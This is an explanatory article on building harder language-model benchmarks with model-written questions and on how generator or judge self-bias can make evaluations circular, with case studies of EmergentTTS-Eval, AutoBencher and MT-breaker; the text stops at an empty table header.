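# Generating harder benchmark questions with language models, and the risk of circular evaluation

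## Harder test questions, and how a benchmark becomes circular

A benchmark for language models is a set of test cases, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Each item consists of a prompt and whatever a grader needs to score the response. For most items, that is an answer key, a stored answer that the grader compares with the response. Some tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, cannot have an answer key, so a second language model, called a judge, usually grades the responses.

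For years people wrote nearly all benchmark questions. Researchers now often use a language model to rewrite existing questions, sometimes over many rounds, into ones that current models get wrong. This is quick and cheap, but scores on a test written by a model may partly reflect resemblance to that model as well as ability, which would make the benchmark circular. Scores can also be biased in the opposite direction. When builders keep questions because a particular model failed them, that model's score understates its ability.

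### Saturation

The demand for harder questions comes from saturation, when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. In response, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Their paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that models had passed 90% on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a popular multiple-choice exam across school and professional subjects. In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% on the new exam. By November 2026 the top score had reached 74.2%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

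The later model had tools, so some of the rise comes from what it could look up or compute, and errors in the exam's answer key mean the highest achievable score is below 100%. Even so, most of the room for improvement was gone after 22 months. Other hard tests have even less room left. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems) and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles).

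How common is this? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They define a saturated benchmark by two conditions: the top models are statistically alike, and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. When only the first holds they speak of stagnation, since a cluster of models stuck at 20% has not solved anything. To put a number on it they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, as fractions, and divide the gap by its standard error:

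R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

Here n is the number of items. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. They call values of 0.7 and above high, and by that measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated.

The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks from more to less saturated, because it depends heavily on the formula used for the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the usual n in that formula with √n, which treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. They do this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 1,000 items, the index is 0.89 (high saturation) with √n but 0.03 (low) with n. When they tried the ordinary n, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation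 of 0.92, where 1 means the same order), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation.

They also looked for what keeps a benchmark useful. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), though the trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation includes n. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Benchmarks made entirely of machine-generated items showed little saturation so far, but they are too new for that to mean much. They advise benchmark builders to use more items, make them harder and refresh them regularly. A language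 model can do all of that faster than any team of human experts could.

Saturation is not bad in itself. If a benchmark is sound and every good model answers nearly every question correctly, the models can do the task, and it may make sense to retire the test.

### Difficulty, separation and validity

The difficulty of a question is the share of models, or of attempts, that fail it. This depends on which models were tested. A question that every tested model failed in early 2025 may be easy for models now.

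Separation is how well a benchmark tells models apart. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, measure it partly by the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the benchmark's highest and lowest scores. That share is 91% for Humanity's Last Exam and 62% for GSM8K, an old set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Because the threshold shrinks with the range, tiny gaps can count as separation when all models score about the same, so they also measure the spread of the middle 80% of scores. That spread is about 30 points for Humanity's Last Exam and 14 for GSM8K. Their overall index, which also rewards room for scores to improve and use by strong models, ranks Humanity's Last Exam 1st and GSM8K 140th of 158 benchmarks.

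Difficulty and separation can come apart completely. Take three models and four items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | right | wrong | 3 of 4 |
| Model B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Model C | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 of 4 |
| Difficulty | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | |
| Pairs of models it tells apart | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |

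Item 4 is the hardest, but all three models fail it, so it distinguishes them no better than item 1, which they all get right. In general, if k of m models fail an item, the item distinguishes k × (m − k) pairs of models. This number is highest when half the models fail and zero when all or none do. A builder who only increases difficulty will end up with items that every model fails, and a benchmark full of items like item 4 would give all three models a score of zero.

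An item that every model fails may still become useful when a stronger model answers it correctly. That depends on whether the item is valid, meaning that it is well posed, has a correct answer key and tests the ability it is meant to test. Item 4 might be a good question that is too hard for all three models, or its answer key might be wrong, and the table would show the same failures either way. This is the main practical concern with using failure to identify good questions, because broken questions reliably produce failures.

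### The rewriting loop

People, and later models, wrote adversarial test items, which are designed to make a model fail. On Dynabench, a platform from 2021, annotators tried to write questions that fooled a live model.

The automated version puts a language model in the annotator's chair. Details differ from system to system, but the general loop has five steps:

1. Seed. The builders pick a starting text, the seed prompt, usually one that a person wrote.
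2. Rewrite. The generator, the language model that writes the items, turns the seed into something harder, for instance by adding a constraint or another step of reasoning.
3. Try. A target model answers the new item, perhaps several times.
4. Check. A checker, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether the item is valid.
5. Keep or rewrite. If the item is valid and hard enough, it goes into the benchmark. If not, the builders drop it or send it back to step 2.

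When a question has an answer key, scoring a response takes little judgment. For Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, takes one answer per question and has a language model check whether it matches the key. Without a key, a judge has to decide how good the response is, which is much more subjective. One model can be generator, target, checker and judge at once.

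Some loops leave out step 3. The generator follows written instructions ("add a constraint", "make the question less direct") without receiving any model's responses, so what makes the items hard depends on the instructions and how the generator interprets difficulty. In other loops, the generator receives the target's answers and uses its mistakes to write the next round of questions. This finds real weaknesses faster but fits the test to one model. An intermediate design uses the target's answers to choose which items to keep but doesn't show those answers to the generator.

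*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a system that can run with or without a target. A user states a goal in ordinary language. Software agents that run on a language model split the goal into subtasks and search for existing datasets with human annotations. For each sample, the system considers two or three ways to turn it into a test item, drafts one, reviews it, repairs it once if necessary and inspects it again. In one case the sample was a photograph of a German Shepherd with its breed label. The system looked up the breed's historical job of keeping a flock within its grazing boundaries, then wrote a question about how to divide herding duties between the dog and its human handlers. None of these steps involves a target.

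In the optional second phase, a model takes the new benchmark, and a "Guidance Agent" reviews its wrong answers. The agent first sets aside faulty items, then compares the remaining errors with the model's correct answers to similar items and notes which cues or distinctions seem to cause trouble. The system uses this guidance to write a new set of items, which the same model then answers.

The generated items were harder and also separated models better, which is what benchmark builders want. Xiong and colleagues could compare generated items with the original samples for six of their 16 benchmarks. Models that scored 80% to 100% on the originals lost between 5.8 and 72.7 percentage points on the generated versions, and the gaps between pairs of models widened by 2.9 to 27.3 points.

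Errors in the items might account for a good part of the smallest drop but almost none of the largest. Human reviewers checked 50 items per benchmark to see whether the evidence supported each item and whether it tested the intended task. They also checked every answer key and found 98.2% correct, with 4% wrong in the worst benchmark. The second phase's contribution is less clear. In a test on three benchmarks, leaving it out cut the share of items that passed final review from 76.7% to 67.7%, while the quality ratings of the finished items stayed about the same. These results measure quality, so they don't show how much of the added difficulty came from studying the target's mistakes.

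### Where circularity enters

GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, generated the questions for these 16 benchmarks. It also helped the human reviewers verify the answer keys, served as one of two judges of question quality, and was then tested on the benchmarks. It came first or tied for first on six of the seven benchmarks that combine images and text.

GPT-6.1-Sol may fully deserve its lead. It is a strong model, the items start from human-labelled data, and it never led the runner-up by more than 5.5 points. But we would see the same result if writing the test had helped it, and there are five places where using a model to build a benchmark can distort the scores.

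The first is the choice of topics. A generator that chooses its own topics may drift towards subjects on which it has plenty to say, which are likely to be subjects it knows. Having the user set a goal, as in BenchHarness, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the generator still picks the datasets.

The wording of questions can also make a benchmark circular, though less obviously. The generator phrases questions in its own way, and a model with similar training may interpret them more easily. This advantage could extend to the generator's whole model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry.

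The answer key is probably the most direct source of circularity. If the generator writes the key, its mistakes become the official answers. A model that makes the same mistakes then gets credit for them, while a model that answers correctly loses points.

Keeping questions because a target model failed them biases the benchmark against that model. Some of those failures were bad luck, and they lower the target's score but not the scores of other models, which weren't used to filter the questions. The size of the penalty depends on what share of the failures was due to chance.

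The last step is grading, where a judge may rate responses from itself or related models too highly, a tendency known as self-preference. The same bias can arise when a model rates the quality of benchmark items. Xiong and colleagues also built versions of three of their benchmarks with four different generators. The two judges scored how well the items fit the intended task, giving GPT-6.1-Sol's versions 99.2 to 100 out of 100 and the other generators' versions 85.4 to 94.8. GPT-6.1-Sol was one of those judges. Human reviewers agreed that its items were good, but we don't know whether they would have scored the other generators' items as much lower.

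A benchmark's topics, wording, answer key and grading all tend to favour the model that generated the questions or the model that judges the answers. A model's self-bias is the extra score it gets on a benchmark that it wrote, graded or both. Selecting questions that a target model gets wrong lowers that model's score. When the generator is also the target, these two effects work in opposite directions, and finding out which is larger requires measuring them.

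### What different studies can establish

A direct test of self-bias would have several models each write a benchmark to the same brief, then run every model on every benchmark. If each model scores higher on its own benchmark than its scores on the others predict, the likely reason is that it wrote the questions. Controlled experiments like this, which change only the generator or the judge, are the best evidence on self-bias, but their results cover only the models and tasks tested.

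Most of the literature consists of case reports, in which builders describe a benchmark they made and how models scored on it. A case report can show that a method produces questions that models fail and reviewers accept. If the builders used only one generator, the report cannot show whether questions from another generator would have produced a different ranking. Some researchers try to detect this effect from existing scores by checking whether the generator's family does better on the benchmark than its scores on other tests would predict. They can cover many models this way with little effort, but a family may do better simply because it is good at the subject.

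A statistical argument can do much to estimate the penalty from selection, because the size of the loss follows from assumptions about how noisy the target's answers are. Checking validity requires audits, in which experts rework the questions and count the bad ones. An audit gives an error rate, but it doesn't show which models the errors help unless the auditors also compare scores before and after the corrections. Developers' accounts of the safety tests they generate with their own models document where such tests influence decisions about real systems, but measuring the bias in those tests would still require one of the other designs.

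## A benchmark built by rewriting prompts on instruction alone

Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025) built *EmergentTTS-Eval*, a test of text-to-speech systems, using a rewriting loop with no target model. Their paper gives the prompts behind the benchmark at length, so readers can work out which model wrote what and check how well the method worked.

### Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, called Evol-Instruct, to produce a large supply of difficult instructions for training a chatbot. Human annotators tire, few of them are experts, and most of the instructions they write are easy, so Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite existing instructions.

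The method rewrites instructions in two ways. Depth rewriting makes an instruction harder: ChatGPT adds a constraint, asks about the issue in more depth, replaces general concepts with specific ones, requires more reasoning steps, or adds complicated input such as a block of structured data. Breadth rewriting produces a new instruction in the same domain that is about as hard but on a rarer subject. In each round, every instruction gets one of these six operations at random. Four rounds turned 52,000 instructions into 250,000.

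Xu and colleagues wrote the prompts to make instructions only "a bit harder", and the prompt for adding constraints allows 10 to 20 extra words, because they feared that a set full of extremely hard instructions would make the trained model generalise worse. They also filtered out rewrites that added nothing to the original, copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, or got only an empty answer or a short apology from ChatGPT. Rejecting what ChatGPT couldn't answer makes sense for training data, since the new model needs a decent answer to learn from. In a benchmark, the same rule would be a serious flaw, because it would remove the questions that the generator itself can't answer.

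In later work on training data, *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) has the model design the rewriting rules too, because rules that experts had written for one domain, such as code, didn't suit another. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024), also on training data, argues in its title that the biggest model is not the best generator.

### Building the 1,645 items

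Manku and colleagues at Boson AI took their seed sentences from BASE-TTS, an earlier speech project whose researchers had put together 20 test sentences in each of seven categories. They kept five categories: questions, emotions, foreign words, syntactic complexity and paralinguistics (sneezes, stutters, drawn-out vowels and other vocal effects suggested by the spelling). They dropped punctuation, which the other categories already cover, and compound nouns, which current systems handled well. They then added complex pronunciation, a category that covers items such as prices, web addresses and formulas.

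To broaden a category, they showed a language model its 20 seed sentences, asked it to identify what kinds of sentence were missing, and had it write 50 more. They tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same prompt and picked the best set for each category by hand. The complex pronunciation category had no seeds, so Claude wrote 60 sentences from a description.

For depth, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each of these texts three times, always starting from the previous version. The benchmark includes the original (depth 0) and all three rewrites.

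| Category | Human seeds | Breadth items | Breadth writer | Depth rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 | 280 |
| Syntactic complexity | 20 | 50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 | 280 |
| Foreign words | 20 | 50 | o3 | 210 | 280 |
| Emotions | 20 | 50 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 210 | 280 |
| Paralinguistics | 20 | 50 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 210 | 280 |
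| Complex pronunciation | 0 | 60 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 180 | 245 |

The last row includes five tongue-twisters, each repeated several times over, which Gemini left alone. The sum is therefore

5 × (20 + 50) × 4 + 60 × 4 + 5 = 1,645

The human seeds make up 100 of these (6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,330 (81%). Except for the tongue-twisters, the totals are exactly four times the number of starting texts, so it seems no text was dropped. This benchmark has no filter like Evol-Instruct's, and the paper gives no error rate for the finished items.

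The depth prompt is clearly adapted from Evol-Instruct. The older prompt named ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the systems the rewrite should make things harder for, and this one names "famous Speech Generation AI systems (e.g., ElevenLabs, Deepgram)". Both companies' systems were later tested on the benchmark. Gemini received no audio from either of them during the rewriting, so it could rely only on its general knowledge of what speech systems get wrong. It had to explain in writing how a change would make the text harder before producing the new version.

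Each category has its own rules. For syntactic complexity, a rewrite could add two to six words using one technique, such as an extra clause or a change of word order. Gemini could also work in a pair of homographs, words with the same spelling but different pronunciations, if they fitted naturally. The prompt includes the line "Prioritize naturalness/grammar over maximizing complexity." One of the starting texts is a 20-word sentence about a council whose reasons for rejecting a popular proposal remain unclear. Gemini made these changes:

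| Depth | Words | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | |
| 1 | 27 | adds "a project detailed extensively"; support the proposal "garnered" becomes support it "was projected to garner" |
| 2 | 33 | adds "and how swiftly they dismissed alternatives" |
| 3 | 39 | adds "expected to object to flawed plans"; "a project" becomes "an object" |

The first rewrite is one word over the limit. The last one uses "object" as both a verb and a noun, which tests whether a system can pick the right pronunciation. But to fit the noun in, Gemini called a proposal "an object", which English speakers wouldn't normally do. The rewrite made the sentence harder but also less natural, despite the instruction.

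Foreign words caused more trouble because languages differ in grammar, and lengthening the foreign part of a sentence often made the sentence awkward by the third round. Manku and colleagues therefore sent each rewrite back to Gemini with instructions to fix the grammar and make the text easier to read.

### Grading and scores

There is no answer key for reading a sentence with the right emotion, so a judge has to compare recordings. The main judge is again Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can process audio. It gets the text, a scoring guide for the category and two recordings in random order, one from the tested system and one from a fixed baseline, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. It scores each recording from 0 to 3 and then names a winner or declares a tie. A system's win rate is

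W = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

so 50% means that the system is level with the baseline.

Win rates ranged from 8.90% for Suno's open model Bark to 65.17% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio. ElevenLabs scored 33.89% and Deepgram 32.44%. Judged by this wide spread, the benchmark separates systems well.

However, part of the spread comes from the voice and the instructions rather than the model. GPT-4o-audio scored 65.17% with the Ballad voice and extra instructions on how to perform each category. It scored 57.95% with the same instructions and the Alloy voice, and 53.76% without the instructions. On emotions alone, switching from Alloy to Ballad raised its score from 61.64% to 88.84%.

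Much of the difficulty in the complex pronunciation category evidently lies in working out how to read numbers and symbols, which a text model can do before any speech system is involved. When Manku and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small text model, spell these out in words before gpt-4o-mini-tts read them, the speech model's win rate rose from 52% to 77%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge.

### Are the deeper items harder?

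Manku and colleagues see clear trends with depth in all six categories except questions and syntactic complexity. They attribute these exceptions to the two categories' dependence on subtler features of delivery, which makes systems differ less at every depth. They also note that both systems in a comparison may struggle with very complex text, which produces more ties, and that strong systems sometimes have weaknesses that only the deeper items expose.

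But win rates can't really show whether items got harder. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system reads an item either well or badly, and that the judge declares a tie when both do well or both do badly. If the tested system does well with probability p and the baseline with probability q, then

W = ½ + (p − q) / 2

W depends only on the difference between p and q. If three rounds of rewriting cut p from 0.9 to 0.5 and q from 0.7 to 0.3, the items have become much harder, but W stays at 60%. W can therefore stay flat while difficulty rises sharply, and a change in W shows only that the rewriting affected one system more than the other. With a different baseline, the same items could show a different trend. The judge's 0-to-3 scores for the baseline at each depth would measure difficulty more directly, but the published breakdown by depth uses win rates.

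The judge may also be missing some of the errors. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) had three linguists label 860 recordings for ten kinds of fault, such as wrong sounds, misplaced stress or unsuitable intonation. Some of the texts came from EmergentTTS-Eval, and the researchers had deliberately put faults in many of the recordings. They tested four audio judges on the same recordings. The judges were better at catching errors in individual words than most other faults, and what they caught depended on the prompt. Questions and complex syntax rely heavily on intonation and pauses, so a judge that misses faults in these would flatten the trend in just those two categories. This is only a plausible explanation, because the study didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro and its judges rated recordings one at a time. The linguists also agreed less about intonation than about most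 other faults.

Nearly every rewrite also adds words, and a longer text gives a system more chances to make mistakes even if it demands no new skill. Two of the tested systems cut their audio short, Tortoise-TTS after about 27 seconds and MiniCPM after 44. The longest items take about 95 seconds to read, so some of the extra difficulty for those two systems comes from their time limits.

Manku and colleagues concede that the third-round items for foreign words and syntax are "somewhat artificial" and that people rarely talk like that, but defend the items as a stress test. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to find out where a system breaks. It is weaker if the aim is to learn which system would read a novel or a customer's email best, since a system could be excellent at both and still stumble over the council example.

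### What the checks on the judge cover

To test whether the results depend on using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Manku and colleagues gave the same recordings to five other judges. One, Qwen 2.5 Omni, often failed to return a usable verdict and otherwise put nearly every system close to 50%, which they describe as near-random behaviour. The other four and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the systems almost identically. Their Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.97. For five judges, that means an average rank correlation of about 0.96 between pairs of judges.

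They agreed much less on the size of the gaps. Sesame1B, an open model, had a win rate of 16% under Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 25% and 31% under the other four. There is no obvious sign of judges favouring their own family. The baseline is an OpenAI system, yet both OpenAI judges gave every competitor from outside OpenAI a higher win rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. (A judge that hears fewer differences would do the same, because it pulls every score towards 50%.)

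The comparison with human listeners is thinner than its headline number suggests. Eight people rated 512 pairs of recordings, about 150 pairs each, covering eight systems against the baseline. Four of the six judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro among them, had a rank correlation of 90.5% with the human ranking. For eight systems without tied ranks the formula is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 84

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. A value of 90.5% means that the squared differences add up to 8, as they would if four pairs of neighbours had swapped places. Qwen 2.5 Omni, the judge with the near-random verdicts, scored 88.1%, for which the sum is 10. That is the next possible value. A test that barely tells the best judge from the worst one can't say much about how good the best one is (though GPT-4o-mini-audio did come out lower, at 76.2%).

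With so few systems, a rough 95% interval around 90.5% runs from about 55% to 98%. The human ranking is also noisy, because there were only 64 pairs per system on average and the raters' agreement on individual pairs was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study supports using the judge to tell weak systems from strong ones, but gives little reason to trust the order of two systems a few points apart.

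All of these checks also keep the texts fixed, so changing the judge tests the grading but not the choice of generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro deepened all 410 starting texts, and these results don't show whether the systems would rank differently on items produced by o3 or Claude from the same texts and prompts. Testing that would require generating the items again with a different model.

No Google speech system took part in the 2025 results, so no model was tested on prompts it had written. But Gemini is both the main writer of the prompts and the main judge. The judge has to infer from the text which emotion or sentence structure the speech system should convey, and Gemini may easily infer the intended reading of its own sentences where a human listener would find it ambiguous.

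### Reuse in 2026

Other developers have since adopted the benchmark. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) includes it in its evaluation. *InteractiveOmni* (2025) uses its texts but measures only how many words came out wrong, which doesn't require a judge of delivery.

*TontaubeV1* (2026) uses the same judging method. It cites the 0.905 correlation but uses a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and doesn't claim that anyone has validated that version against human judgments. In its one comparison with listeners, they preferred its system to Fish Audio S2 Pro in 70.25% of choices. The judge's score for prosody (rhythm, intonation and pacing) was 82.1%. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because listeners had to choose a winner while the judge could declare ties, but they are consistent with a judge that ranks the systems correctly and exaggerates the difference between them.

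*Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (Fish Audio Team, 2026) reuses five of the benchmark's six categories, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and the same baseline. For several systems, the word error rates match those from 2025 in every category, so these are presumably the same recordings. But the average win rate over the five categories rose from about 70% to 77% for GPT-4o-audio with the Ballad voice, and fell from 32% to 25% for Deepgram. Manku and colleagues found that repeated runs of the judge changed win rates by less than one point, so chance can't explain these shifts, though a revised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might. Whatever the cause, win rates from different papers are not comparable, even when the papers name the same judge and baseline.

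Fish Audio S2 came first with 81.88%, but Gemini 3 Pro had rewritten all the texts before the system read them, to bring out its ability to follow instructions about delivery. Fish Audio S1, the previous version, scored 36.88%. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new speech model and how much from the rewriting. The rewriting could account for a good deal of it, given how much spelling out the symbols helped gpt-4o-mini-tts.

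Google's speech systems now also appear in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash's speech version scored 79.10% with extra instructions and 78.00% without, behind only Fish Audio S2, and the Pro version scored 73.00%. A Gemini model wrote most of the items, a Gemini model graded the recordings, and Gemini systems took two of the top three places. These systems may simply be very good at reading aloud. GPT-4o-audio, from a rival family, scored less than two points below the better of them, which makes a large advantage for Google unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

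## Loops guided by the tested model's failures

Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote its sentences for speech systems without access to audio of them, so it had to predict what would be hard for the systems. A builder can instead run a target model on each batch of items and use the results to guide the next batch. The effect on the finished test depends on whether the loop adjusts the topic of the questions, the wording of a single text, or the settings of a task template.

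### Searching for topics the target knows badly

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the generator and three weaker models as targets: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B. All of these models are now far behind the best, but the method is still a clear example of treating benchmark design as an optimisation problem.

GPT-4 Turbo doesn't try to make individual questions harder. It looks for topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, on which questions turn out to be hard. To compare topics, Li and colleagues put three aims into numbers. If a_m is model m's accuracy on the questions about a topic and ā is the average over all models, then

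difficulty = 1 − max(a_m)

separation = mean of |a_m − ā|

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between a_m and â_m

Difficulty here is the error rate of the best model. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, difficulty is 0.1 and separation 0.067. The â_m in the third formula is the accuracy that a linear regression predicts for model m from its scores on existing benchmarks. Novelty is near 0 if the topic ranks the models just as older tests would lead one to expect. The score to maximise is

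J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separation

with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10, because separation is a much smaller number than the other two. A topic also has to be reasonably important, which for factual subjects means that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

Noise in the models' answers raises novelty. If every model guessed at random, the ranking would be random and no regression on earlier scores could predict it. The separation term works against this, since random guessers all score about the same.

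One run of the search goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics. Its prompt lists the topics from earlier rounds with the target's accuracy on each, and asks for new ones on which accuracy will be low.
2. The system drops topics without enough page views.
3. For each remaining topic, the system retrieves Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 Turbo uses them to write 50 questions with answers.
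4. The target answers without seeing the articles, and its accuracy joins the list.
5. After eight rounds, all 17 models in the study answer the trial questions. The topic with the highest J wins, and GPT-4 Turbo writes 300 to 500 questions on it.

Eight rounds of five topics, with 50 questions per topic, produce at most 2,000 trial questions, and a run costs about $15. Testing all 17 models on the trial questions and the final set adds about $45.

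The fresh questions in the last step are important because a topic can look hard partly by chance, if the models happened to do badly on those particular 50 questions. New questions remove that effect, but the choice of topic still puts any model that happens to know little about it at a disadvantage.

Most of the difficulty depends on the hidden articles. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without them, the best models got everything right (a difficulty of 0) and the median model scored 95%. For mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo instead has the advantage of writing Python code to compute each answer, while the target has to work without Python.

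Li and colleagues compared the results with subjects from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), the multiple-choice exam that models have since saturated. They also had crowdworkers write questions on the topics that the search had chosen:

| | History | Economics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty: MMLU subjects | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.400 |
| Difficulty: AutoBencher | 0.440 | 0.321 | 0.475 |
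| Difficulty: crowdworkers, same topics | 0.269 | 0.130 | 0.268 |
| Novelty: MMLU subjects | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Novelty: AutoBencher | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Novelty: crowdworkers, same topics | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The headline gains, 22 points in difficulty and 27 in novelty, match the averages over these three subjects. But the science baseline looks like a mistake. The paper lists Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on those subjects as 81%, which implies a difficulty of 0.19 or less, so the real gain may be larger. Li and colleagues also write that the improvement held in every domain, but the reported difficulty in their multilingual test fell from 0.606 to 0.113, perhaps because two numbers were swapped. In mathematics, difficulty rose from 0.386 to 0.514 while separation fell from 0.178 to 0.122.

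Wrong answer keys explain only a little of the difficulty. Crowdworkers checked the answers, with computer science PhD students checking the mathematics, and found 5% wrong (about 3% in mathematics and economics and 7% in history and science). These checks could miss bad questions, because a bad question can still have a defensible answer. For example, one published science question asks for the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried organic matter "below normal", and the answer key gives "2.0 to 2.5% below normal".

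The crowdworkers' questions help show whether the topics themselves are hard or only GPT-4 Turbo's questions about them are. In history, they account for half of the gain in difficulty over MMLU, and in economics, just over a quarter. The rest must come from what GPT-4 Turbo asked and how. It could have asked about more obscure details, used stranger wording or made more errors.

The most striking case is Gemini Pro, which usually ranked sixth or seventh of the 17 models but came between 14th and 16th on the three chosen topics: Fordism (the economics of mass production), the Permian extinction and secret societies. On the questions crowdworkers wrote about these topics, it came 15th on Fordism, 5th on the Permian extinction and 8th on secret societies. Only the weakness on Fordism appeared in both sets of questions, though ranks based on about 50 questions are noisy.

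Li and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate the economics questions. The GPT and Claude models stayed in the same relative order, but the best model's error rate rose from 32% to 59%.

### Rewriting a text until a translator fails

Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, apply the feedback to single items. They watched seven practitioners look for weaknesses in translation software. Six of them kept editing a text that had caused a small error, hoping to provoke a bigger one, before they tried a new kind of input. Their method, MT-breaker, copies this:

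1. The target translator translates a seed text.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the text and its translation and changes the text to make it harder to translate.
3. The target translates the new version, and Gemini revises it again with the whole history in view.
4. After ten revisions, the system scores every translation and keeps the version with the worst one.

If s₀ is the seed and tᵢ the translation of version sᵢ, then each new version is

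sᵢ₊₁ = LLM(s₀, …, sᵢ; t₀, …, tᵢ)

and the output is the sᵢ for which the estimated quality of tᵢ is lowest. That estimate needs no reference translation. It averages the scores of MetricX, a model that Google trained to judge translations, and a Gemini model prompted to do the same, both on a scale where 100 is perfect.

The seeds were 100 English texts from a 2024 translation competition. The targets were Google Translate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, translating into Czech, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Polish. Translation quality fell with each revision and began to level off around the tenth.

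In one run with Czech as the target language, the seed was a student pilot's remark about practising "stalls and slow flight". Gemini replaced slow flight with "spins, and then some unusual attitudes", and the average score fell from 69 to 52. The scores are also noisy. In the same run, the English text did not change from the sixth version to the tenth, yet its score ranged from 55 to 72. A method that keeps the lowest of eleven such scores will make its texts look somewhat harder than they are.

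Zouhar and colleagues compared several ways of producing hard texts. In the seedless version of MT-breaker, Gemini also writes the starting text. In one-shot generation, Gemini writes a hard text from instructions alone. In the "best of ten" variant, Gemini writes ten such texts and the worst-translated one is kept, so that this method gets roughly as many attempts as MT-breaker.

| | Original texts | One-shot | One-shot, best of ten | MT-breaker, seedless | MT-breaker, seeded |
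|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality (Gemini) | 89.8 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 45.4 | 67.5 |
| Translation quality (MetricX) | 87.3 | 76.1 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 76.8 |
| Naturalness, 0–100 | 92.9 | 57.5 | 54.2 | 29.8 | 82.7 |
| Grammaticality, 0–100 | 92.3 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 94.2 | 87.7 |
| Diversity (higher is more varied) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Distinct topics | 247 | 126 | 131 | 148 | 262 |
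| Words per text | 33 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 40 |

One-shot generation kept producing the same few texts, including "It is what it is" and the quick brown fox. Seedless rewriting produced by far the hardest texts, but also the least natural. Seeded rewriting kept the variety of the originals and most of their naturalness, but its texts were much easier than the seedless ones. It beat the best of ten one-shot texts on only one of the two scorers, and its texts were a fifth longer than the originals, which leaves more room for errors.

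Giving Gemini the quality scores during the loop didn't help the version with seeds and made the seedless version worse. Zouhar and colleagues think that Gemini then spent most of its revisions on whichever draft had the lowest score so far, even when that draft was a dead end. They also tried other models as rewriters. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the hardest but least varied texts. They found no sign that a model writes easier texts for itself, though all of these writers came from Google.

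#### Transfer to other translators

The next table shows the quality of five translators' output on seedless texts. Each row is a set of texts that Gemini wrote against one translator, and each column is a translator. Gemini wrote no set against OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Target during writing | Google Translate | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
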